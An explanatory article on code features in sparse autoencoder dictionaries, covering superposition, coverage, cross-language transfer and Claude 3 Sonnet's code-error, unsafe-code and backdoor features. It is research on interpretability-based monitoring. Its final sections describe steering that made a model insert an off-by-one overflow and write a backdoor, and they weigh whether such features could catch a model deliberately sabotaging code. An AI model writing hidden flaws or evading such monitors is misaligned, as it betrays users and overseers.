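# Code features in sparse dictionaries, and whether dictionaries trained on prose or chat contain them

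## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean for a code feature to be missing?

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that researchers learn from a language model's internal activity, so that each snapshot of the activity is roughly a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary, called a feature, is a direction together with its strength on each token (a word or piece of a word). Many features match things people already have names for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm or a mistake in a program. Researchers usually learn a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of the method.

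A code feature is one whose strong activations come from a property of program text, such as its syntax, what it does, a bug, or a security hole. Code matters for safety because language models now write much of the software they could damage, and a flaw in a program remains after the conversation that produced it ends. If a model represents "this line is exploitable" while writing the line, it would be very useful to detect that representation. A dictionary can help only if it contains a corresponding feature, and one trained mostly on prose or chat may not.

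### Features as directions

When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 numbers each. Each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions in that space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the activation extends along its direction. When several concepts are present, their contributions add.

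A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plainly represents more than 512 concepts. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can use these extra directions. In one experiment, a network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm when features are rarely active together.

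The assumption is an idealisation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A dictionary of single directions can capture these features only in pieces.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The equations below follow Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into feature strengths:

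$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The decoder adds the features back up into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss, which is the average, over every activation in the dictionary's training data, of

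$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\left(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_F\|\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $D$ numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages $D$, and $F$ is the number of features, normally much larger than $D$. The encoder computes feature $i$ by matching the input against the vector $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$, and the bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets how strong the match must be for the feature to be active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The double bars denote length.

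The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Each strength is multiplied by the length of $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Other designs get sparsity differently (a TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and zeroes the rest), but the encoder and decoder are much the same. No term in the loss rewards interpretable features, which researchers hope to get as a by-product.

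The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active over a sample of ten million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, so a dictionary's size can be a poor guide to how many concepts it holds.

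### A worked example

Consider this line of Python:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

The code builds an SQL database command by pasting in whatever a user typed as `name`. Someone who types `' OR '1'='1` gets every row in the table, which is an example of an attack called SQL injection.

In this invented example, the model has only three dimensions and its activation at the first plus sign is $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1, 3)$. The dictionary has four features. Each feature's encoder pattern equals its direction, every encoder bias is −0.2, the decoder offset is zero, and $\lambda = 0.4$.

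| Feature | Direction | Before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | (1, 0, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| SQL text | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Joining strings | (0, 0, 1) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cookery | (−2/3, −2/3, −1/3) | −3.2 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (1.8, 0.8, 2.8). Its squared error is 0.12 and the activity penalty is 0.4 × 5.4 = 2.16, for a loss of 2.28. A perfect reconstruction from the same three features would have a loss of 0.4 × 6 = 2.40. Because of the penalty, reconstructing everything slightly too small gives a lower loss. This known defect is called shrinkage.

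The cookery feature shows how four features can fit into three dimensions. On a token from a recipe, the activation might be (−2, −2, −1). The first three features are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero, and the cookery feature is 2.8. This works as long as few tokens involve both recipes and Python.

None of the four features represents SQL injection. The three active ones would be just as active on `"SELECT * FROM " + "users"`, which joins two fixed strings and is harmless.

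### Testing what a feature means

Features come without labels, so researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which a feature is most active, and looking for what those passages share. This takes little effort, but it can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes. Anyone reading its strongest examples would label it "apostrophes", but it stayed inactive on many apostrophes, and other features covered the ones in words like "we'll" and "don't".

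That feature has high specificity (precision, in classifier terms), meaning that when it is active, the concept is present. Its sensitivity (recall) is lower, because the concept can be present without the feature being active. Templeton and colleagues checked specificity for four hand-picked features by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, but weak ones matched less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team found sensitivity much harder to measure.

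Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, later measured how reliably a feature activates on text similar to its known examples, which they call its sensitivity. They collected passages that activate a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. In a dictionary of a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the sampled features scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad test passages do not explain the failures, because human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. Most interpretable features therefore responded reliably, but a minority did not, and their strongest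 examples don't show which ones are unreliable. Wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average. The test also excluded any feature too rare to yield 15 examples in two million tokens, which probably rules out many of the features needed to search for unusual security holes.

All of this concerns what activates a feature. To learn whether a feature affects the output, researchers intervene. Steering sets its strength to some chosen value $f_i'$ and lets the model continue from the edited activation:

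$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

This form of the edit does not change the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. With the bridge feature set to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Ablation is the special case $f_i' = 0$. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated their apostrophe feature, the main effect was to make "s" less likely as the next token, as expected if the feature helps predict possessives.

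Steering and ablation can also mislead. Steering usually needs strengths outside the natural range. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which an edit changes a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Conversely, ablating a feature the model uses may change nothing, because a second pathway does the same job.

### Two sets of training data

The model's training data determines which concepts the model represents. The dictionary is trained on activations that researchers collect by running text through the finished model. That text affects which of the model's concepts get an entry in the dictionary, and a concept that is rare in the text often gets none. The text can differ a lot from the model's own training data. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on conversations between a human and an assistant, but the text used to train its dictionaries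 contained no conversations in that format.

The effect of the second set is clearest when the model stays fixed. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took existing dictionaries for a Gemma model and trained them further on chat logs. This raised the cosine similarity between the direction associated with refusing harmful requests and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large public set of dictionaries, found that reconstruction was worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. It conjectures that this is because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text.

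### Four states of a concept

A model may represent the concept "code that allows SQL injection". A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, can give evidence of this without a dictionary. If the model does represent the concept, the concept can be in one of four states in a given dictionary.

It may have its own feature, with high specificity and sensitivity. That feature is active on the Python line above and on its equivalents in PHP or Java, but inactive on the safe version, which passes `name` to the database separately from the command.

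The concept may instead be merged into a broader one. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for security vulnerabilities in general, which is equally active on SQL injection and buffer overflows. This feature can show that code has a vulnerability but not which kind, so as a detector of SQL injection it has good sensitivity and poor specificity. Small dictionaries are prone to this problem. Enlarging them often helps because a broad feature can be replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

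A third possibility is that the concept is spread over several features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Features for SQL text, joining strings and user input might together specify SQL injection in the same way, though none is about security. A dictionary can also split a concept too finely, with separate features for SQL injection in Python and in PHP.

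Absorption is a worse form of spreading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", because a feature for the word "short" also represented its first letter. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested and traced it to the sparsity penalty. Suppose one concept always implies another, and each contributes a perpendicular component of length 1. When both are present, two separate features incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single feature pointing along the sum incurs only about $1.41\lambda$. Since SQL injection always implies a security vulnerability, a dictionary with a good SQL injection feature may have a general vulnerability feature that is inactive on SQL injection, and a monitor that checked only the general feature would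 miss it.

Finally, the concept may be left in the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. This happens when the model's activation contains the concept but no combination of the dictionary's features captures it. In the toy example, deleting the "SQL text" feature would leave the reconstruction at (1.8, 0, 2.8), with the entire SQL component in the error. Real errors have this kind of structure too. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) shows that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector from the activation, and attributes part of that half to features the dictionary had not learned. It also finds that large and small dictionaries mostly reconstruct the same passages poorly, which is a reason to doubt that size alone will recover everything.

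Real cases will be mixtures, but the states can be told apart in practice. Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the single best feature, then the best two, and so on. A clear jump in accuracy when another feature is added is a sign that the concept is spread across features. If a probe on even a large group of features is much less accurate than a probe on the raw activation, the next place to look is the reconstruction error.

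"We found no feature for X" is therefore compatible with three of the four states, with a model that never represented X, and with a search that overlooked the right entry. It also applies only to the dictionary that was searched. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that overall quality measures and the reproducibility of individual features respond differently to more training data, so two dictionaries that look equally good may not contain the same features.

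### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the concepts a model represents in some domain that have a usable feature in the dictionary. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, made the idea precise for models trained on records of board games, where it is possible to write down in advance what a good dictionary should contain. For chess, their list $G$ included all 768 combinations of a piece and a square. Their measure is

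$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_i\ F_1(f_i, g)$$

For each concept $g$, they treat every feature as a detector that is on when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and keep the best $F_1$ score. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a feature needs both to score well. The overall score is the average of these best scores across concepts, and a value of 1 means that every concept on the list has a perfect detector. Calculating the share of concepts with a usable detector would require deciding what $F_1$ score counts as usable.

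The measure credits only single features, so a concept spread evenly over five of them scores badly even though the dictionary contains the information. The score also depends on the list of concepts being checked, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. In chess, the positions of the pieces form a natural list. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a model represents about code, so any coverage figure for code will partly reflect which concepts someone thought to look for.

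## What code features have been found, and do they hold across programming languages?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published the first large survey of features in a commercial model, based on the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, known by their sizes as 1M, 4M and 34M. Anthropic's earlier dictionaries came from a one-layer toy model, and nobody knew whether the method would find anything as abstract as "this program is broken" in a model that people used for real work. All three dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, at a single point halfway through the model. The team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract features, and the residual stream took less compute to work with than the layers' internal activations.

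Templeton and colleagues found their code features by looking for them, since nobody has read through millions of features. They examined two closely, both from the 1M dictionary, and chose programming because it allows exact statements about whether something is correct. They also report features for syntax, type signatures, unsafe code and backdoors.

It is hard to tell from hand-picked examples how consistently a dictionary finds such features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, found counterparts for only 7 of the 22 safety-related features it checked from the paper's list for the 1M dictionary among those listed for the 34M dictionary. A reader replied that the lists were never exhaustive and bet that a proper search would find more, so the count may reflect which features Anthropic chose to list more than which ones the dictionaries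 contain.

### The code error feature

The first of the two, 1M/1013764 (feature number 1,013,764 in the 1M dictionary), was found in a short Python session that defines a function `add(left, right)`, which returns `left + rihgt`, and then calls `add(1, 2)`. The feature is active almost continuously from the misspelt name onwards.

Templeton and colleagues tried to rule out several less interesting explanations. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they put the same misspelling into C and into Scheme, which looks very different from Python and writes the sum as `(+ left rihgt)`. The feature was active in both. It was inactive on an English request for directions that included "turn rihgt", so it doesn't respond to every typo. Nor does it respond only to typos in code, since it was also active on `1 / 0` and on a function call to print "hello" −1 times, neither of which contains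 a typo.

The last example is odd, because Python accepts that call and prints nothing. The feature therefore isn't limited to code that crashes. In the dictionary's training text, it was active on array overflows, false assertions such as `1==2`, attempts to add a string to a number, and writes to a null pointer. It was also active where a program exited with a nonzero code, which is how programs report failure. So "something has gone wrong here" may be a better label than "bug".

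The team then steered the feature. When they set it to three times its maximum on a correct version of the program, the model output a made-up error message that Python cannot add an integer to an integer. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on the misspelt version, the model predicted 3, the output the program would give without the typo. When the misspelt version was also followed by `>>>`, Python's prompt for a new line, the steered model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. Templeton and colleagues warn that this last result depends on details of the prompt.

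These experiments are good evidence that the direction is connected to how the model handles errors, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature in normal use. ReLU prevents a feature's strength from going below zero, so the dictionary never assigns real text a strength of minus five times the maximum. Setting the feature to zero on the misspelt program would be a more direct test. If the model still predicted the error, something else would be carrying the information.

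The evidence across languages is also limited, because the controlled test used three languages but only one bug. The natural examples help a little, since some involve writing to null pointers, which Python does not have, and so must come from other languages. Templeton and colleagues do not claim that the feature covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent particular kinds. If they are right, absorption could leave the general feature inactive on the bugs that have their own features.

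### The addition feature

The other feature, 1M/697189, is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It depends on what the function does, as the following program shows:

```
def foo(x, y):
    return x + y
def goo(x, y):
    return x * y
def bar(x, y):
    return foo(x, y)
tmp = bar(1, 2)
```

Here `bar` contains no plus sign, but it calls `foo`, which adds, and the feature is active on `bar`. If `bar` calls `goo` instead, the feature is inactive, even though the rest of the program is the same and still defines an addition function at the top. A feature for plus signs, or for programs that mention addition, would not behave like this. The model has to follow the call from one function to another to produce the right answer, and the result is visible in a single feature.

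Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the feature contributes to the model's answers. They used attribution, which estimates how much a feature pushes the model towards one next token over another:

$$a_i = f_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{A} - \ell_{B}\right)$$

Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the model's scores for the two candidate tokens, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation $\mathbf{x}$ most increases the gap between them. A feature gets a large attribution if it is strongly active and its direction aligns with that gradient. When the model had to run code containing an addition function, the addition feature was among the ten features with the strongest attributions.

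The team also tested the addition feature by steering. They showed the model a function that multiplies its inputs and asked for the output on 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum, it answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its arguments.

The published examples are all in Python, so it is unknown whether this feature also responds to code in other languages. It ought to be a good candidate, because it tracks what code does regardless of how the code looks.

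### From Python to other languages

Templeton and colleagues also collected features for syntax and other low-level elements of code. Coloring each token by its active feature produces something like a code editor's syntax highlighting. They chose the features mainly because they were active on Python, then tested them on other languages. Some carried over to Java, which is fairly similar to Python, but they did not carry over to Haskell, which is much less similar. The team guesses that more abstract features are more likely to span many languages, but at the time it had only one concrete example, the code error feature.

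This finding comes from looking at pictures, not from counts. Choosing features on Python also favours ones that are specific to Python, and a search that started from Haskell might have found a different set that works in more languages. Even so, a researcher who finds a useful feature in Python has to check it again in every other language that matters.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, come closer to a measurement. They used existing public dictionaries of 131,072 features each, one for Google's Gemma 2 9B and one for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to match programs that do the same job in seven languages. They ran each program through the model, averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens, and multiplied the average by a weight that favours rare features:

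$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs in the pool and $\mathrm{df}(f)$ is the number on which feature $f$ is active at all. A feature that is active on every program gets a weight of zero. They then ranked the candidates by the cosine similarity of their weighted feature lists.

With the Gemma dictionary, 73% of the top six results were correct. Raw activations scored 68%, and a random dictionary with the same weighting scored 63%, so the learned features do capture some information shared across languages. All these scores are inflated because the pool includes the query program itself, which counts as a correct result. But simply comparing the words in the programs scored 75%. The programs keep many of the same identifiers in every language, so the benchmark can't distinguish features for what a program does from features for what its variables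 are called.

Yang and colleagues ran a better test on proof assistants, which are systems for writing mathematics as code that a computer can check. They took problems written for one proof assistant, Lean 4, removed names and comments, and searched for the same problems in another. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct match, so 1 is perfect. In searches from Lean 4 to HOL Light, the features scored 0.90, compared with 0.74 for the best word or character comparison and 0.54 for raw activations. In one successful match, the largest contribution came from a feature for floor and rounding operations, but both statements contain the word "floor", so some surface clues remained.

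In correct matches between programs, as in those between proof statements, half of the similarity was spread over 10 to 21 features rather than concentrated in one or two universal ones. Matches between entries in knowledge databases usually depended on one or two rare features. If programs in different languages resemble each other through many small overlaps, the code error feature may be unusual, and a single detector that works in every language may be hard to find.

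The evidence above concerns resemblance, but *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* tested whether a direction from one language changes a model's behaviour in another. The 2024 paper built steering vectors that improve predictions of variable types in StarCoderBase-1B, a small model for code. Vectors built from TypeScript helped in Python nearly as much as vectors built from Python did, and vice versa. The two languages have similar approaches to types, so the result is weak evidence about a pair like Python and Haskell. It also shows only that the model has a shared direction, which a dictionary might or might not have a feature for.

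### Neurons shared between languages

Dictionaries for models specialised in code seem to be rare, and the main comparisons across programming languages in such models count neurons, the individual units in a model's own layers, instead of features. Neurons are an imperfect substitute for features. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of those features the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Neurons shared across languages are therefore only weak evidence that features are shared.

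Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to English or to one of 11 programming and markup languages. They measured how often each neuron was active on each language, switched off those whose activity was most concentrated, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting each language. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a language's neurons harmed that language much more than the others in most cases, but not for Java or C#. In CodeLlama 7B, whose later training was mostly on code, only English showed a clear language-specific effect. They suggest that this training left CodeLlama's neurons highly shared among programming languages.

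The selection method may be part of the reason. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on code generation. Switching off the supposed Python neurons reduced the Python score by 8% and the JavaScript score by 36%. They argue that activity alone is a poor guide to what a neuron does. Their own score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of the gradient of the model's prediction error, so it is large only if the neuron is active and the prediction depends on it. They count a neuron as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

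The table gives the percentage of programming problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved within three attempts after Yin and colleagues set various groups of neurons to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 41 | 49 | 48 | 35 |
| 315 specific to Go | 45 | 44 | 49 | 38 | 4 |
| 1,008 specific to Java | 45 | 46 | 27 | 43 | 35 |
| 2,290 specific to C++ | 48 | 31 | 32 | 7 | 25 |
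| 4,656 specific to Python | 8 | 9 | 37 | 29 | 27 |
| 4,656 at random | 38 | 37 | 40 | 37 | 31 |

Java has fairly specific neurons. Go is the clearest case. Removing 315 neurons nearly eliminates the model's ability to write Go but barely affects Python. Removing the Python neurons also impairs JavaScript, but not in the other model Yin and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. There, removing the Python neurons cut Python from 77% to 44%, while JavaScript only fell from 98% to 97%. The extent to which two languages share neurons seems to depend heavily on the model.

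Yin and colleagues also identified a group of neurons, fewer than 0.9% of the total, that matter in all five languages. Removing them reduced both models' scores to zero in every language. They interpret this group as representing universal programming constructs. But removing the same number of random neurons from Llama cut its scores by between 54% (in Python) and 77% (in Go), and removing neurons that the model needs to produce any text at all would also reduce its scores to zero. The collapse alone therefore seems to be weak evidence for their interpretation.

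Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared individual constructs in Python and Rust, rather than whole languages, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For a construct such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contain a real loop and decoys that contain the word "for" in a comment, a string or a variable name. Wilam attributed a neuron to the loop if it was active on all the real loops but not consistently active on the decoys. Wilam then divided the number of neurons shared by the Python and Rust sets by the size of the smaller set.

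The overlap was 53% in DeepSeek and 34% in Qwen for loops, and 15% and 4% for function definitions, which Python writes with `def` and Rust with `fn`. Across seven pairs of constructs, the overlap averaged 39% in DeepSeek and 20% in Qwen. Wilam counts anything above 10% as shared, so all seven pairs qualify in DeepSeek and six qualify in Qwen, where imports pass narrowly at 13%. Larger sets overlap more by chance, so chance may account for some of the difference between the models.

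Wilam's decoys filter out neurons that respond to the keyword alone, which the matching experiments could not do. However, the method misses weaker signals. For some constructs, the sets of neurons were so small that removing them had no measurable effect, yet linear probes on Qwen could tell real Python constructs from decoys with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer. Sparse dictionaries are meant to recover information spread thinly over many neurons, so they might show more sharing than neurons do, but nobody seems to have run Wilam's comparison on one.

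The three neuron studies also place the shared part of a model at different depths, though they measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Yin and colleagues compared average activations on the same function in different languages and found the greatest similarity in the middle, around layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32. Kargaran and colleagues tested whether a program's activation is closer to that of its own translation than to that of any other program, and by that measure agreement kept rising almost to the last layer. Wilam's signal for particular constructs peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Because results vary by layer, a failure to transfer in one dictionary, such as the Haskell result from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, may not hold for other layers of the same model.

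### Features shared by code and prose

A dictionary trained mostly on prose is less of a handicap if the features it learns are also active on code with the same meaning. There are some signs that models connect prose and code. While a model translated programs, Kargaran and colleagues read off the words its middle layers would produce if they were the last layers. English words and keywords from several programming languages appeared before the correct token did. During a translation from Java to Rust, where Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots, the middle layers of CodeLlama produced words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language.

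Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied dictionary features using pictures made of text. They used ASCII art, which arranges characters into a drawing, and SVG files, which describe a drawing in code as a list of circles, lines and curves. They removed all comments and labels. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face, and on descriptions of eyes in several human languages. They found similar features for mouths, noses and other body parts in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short notes that Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat like a colleague's preliminary experiments.

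Whether a feature for eyes is active on a line of SVG that draws a small black circle depends on the code before it. The feature became active only after an earlier circle had established the outline of a face, and it stopped being active when the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the code for that outline. In a dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose code below the eye code. The order of two shapes doesn't affect the picture unless they overlap, but the model reads from top to bottom and can't use context it hasn't reached. The same limit would apply to security. If a line becomes dangerous only because of a later line, a feature couldn't respond to the danger when the model reads the first line.

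The features could also be wrong. After the team moved the curves that formed the dog's mouth and tail away from its eyes, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle.

Some of these features influence what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues looked for features that were active on plain sentences about things like smiles and cats, then steered them while the model copied an SVG smiley. Lowering a "say smile" feature straightened the mouth at intermediate strengths and turned it into a frown at higher ones. Raising a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers. Features that promote a word in the output worked better for steering than features that respond to the thing in the input.

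So a search in prose can find a feature that works on code, at least for code like SVG. SVG is an easy case because the files describe objects that people constantly write about in prose, and the feature only needs to recognise what is depicted. Race conditions and missing bounds checks have no visual form, and people write about them in prose far less often than they write about eyes.

### Features named after their strongest activations

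Nearly all the labels in this section come from passages where a feature is strongly active, but most activations are weak. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the labels therefore give a false sense of security. It estimates by eye, from Anthropic's own graph, that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label fits less than 10% of its activations, and that the text at a typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. It also argues that shutting down an AI whenever the code error feature is active would cause far too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would let real errors through. It gives no measurements of the code error feature, so this last argument extrapolates from the bridge feature.

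In a later, extreme case, one feature in the Gemma dictionary that Yang and colleagues used was automatically labelled "mathematical or programming notation" but is active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, a large general collection of text. Before they added the rarity weight, it was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches they analysed, including matches between terms unrelated to mathematics or programming. Anyone who identified code features by looking for "programming" in the label would have included this one.

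Templeton and colleagues had already offered several possible reasons why weak activations fit the labels less well. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, or a feature may respond weakly to things related to its main concept. The dictionary may also have separated the concepts badly, or features that are not quite perpendicular may interfere with each other. But they argue that the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does, and those match the labels well. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they report that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

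That is a reasonable answer for steering, where the experimenter chooses the strength, but it is less reassuring for using the feature to detect bugs. The published tests of the code error feature use errors about as blatant as a misspelt variable or a division by zero. If activation strength does reflect confidence, a subtle or deliberately hidden bug would activate the feature only weakly, and the label is least reliable for weak activations.

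## Are there features for security vulnerabilities and backdoors?

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries contain at least one feature each for security vulnerabilities and backdoors. Templeton and colleagues list three safety-relevant code features: an unsafe code feature (1M/570621), a backdoor feature (34M/1385669) and the code error feature. A backdoor here is a hidden way into a computer system that bypasses its normal security. In machine learning, the word also means a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Most later research on dictionaries and backdoors is about this second kind.

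### The unsafe code and backdoor features

Templeton and colleagues usually looked for features by running a few well-chosen prompts and seeing which features were active. For unsafe code they searched more systematically. They took a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs, recorded the strength $f_i$ of each feature on them, and fitted a linear classifier, which computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_i \beta_i f_i$$

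and labels a program vulnerable if the score is high enough. A feature with a large positive weight $\beta_i$ is a candidate for "this code is unsafe". It is only a candidate, because a dictionary with a million features will contain some that separate a small dataset by luck. In this case the feature also turned out to be active on security vulnerabilities in the dictionary's own training text.

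Both features are broader than their names. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, and although the dictionaries were trained only on text, the unsafe code feature is active on pictures of people getting around security measures. The backdoor feature is active on discussions of backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers (which secretly record what someone types). "Bypassing security" and "concealed access or spying" might be better labels. This abstraction is impressive, but a feature this broad probably can't be used to identify which kind of vulnerability a program has.

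### One missing byte

To test whether the unsafe code feature affects what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short C program to complete, which copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. Normally, Claude reserved the memory and copied the text like this:

```
char *dest = malloc(strlen(str1) + 1);
strcpy(dest, str1);
```

With the feature set to five times its maximum, Claude left out the `+ 1`.

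"Hello, World!" has 13 characters, and `strlen` returns 13, but C ends each string with a zero byte, so the string takes up 14 bytes. `strcpy` copies all 14. If the program has reserved only 13, the last byte is written past the end of the reserved memory, which is a buffer overflow. Here it would probably do no harm, because memory allocators usually round small requests up. In other programs the extra zero can overwrite part of a neighbouring value, and attackers have used single-byte overflows to take control of software.

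The steered program also never frees the memory it allocated. This is a bug, but hardly a security vulnerability in a program that exits immediately. It is therefore hard to tell from this example whether the feature makes Claude write insecure code specifically or just careless code.

Steering the backdoor feature gave a more obvious result. Claude wrote a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it, with helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`. Because the name gives the backdoor away, the output looks more like a tutorial than an attempt to hide one, as one might expect from a feature that is active on discussions of backdoors.

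### Reading, discussing and writing vulnerable code

A model might read the SQL injection line from the first section in someone's program, read an article about why such lines are dangerous, or deliberately write the line for a user who wanted safe code. If a feature were active in all three situations, its activation would not show whether the model was sabotaging code or reading about security.

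The unsafe code feature covers at least the first two. Templeton and colleagues use it as an example of a feature that responds to both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, in this case vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. They describe the backdoor feature as active on discussions and pictures, so it is unclear whether it would respond to a working backdoor that nobody had labelled.

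Neither result is much evidence about writing vulnerable code on purpose. Steering shows that an artificially strong push along a direction makes the model write a flaw, but not that the feature is active when a model deliberately writes one without steering. Templeton and colleagues make the same distinction about lying, noting that a model can have knowledge of lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. They also say they have not shown that any of their features are useful for safety.

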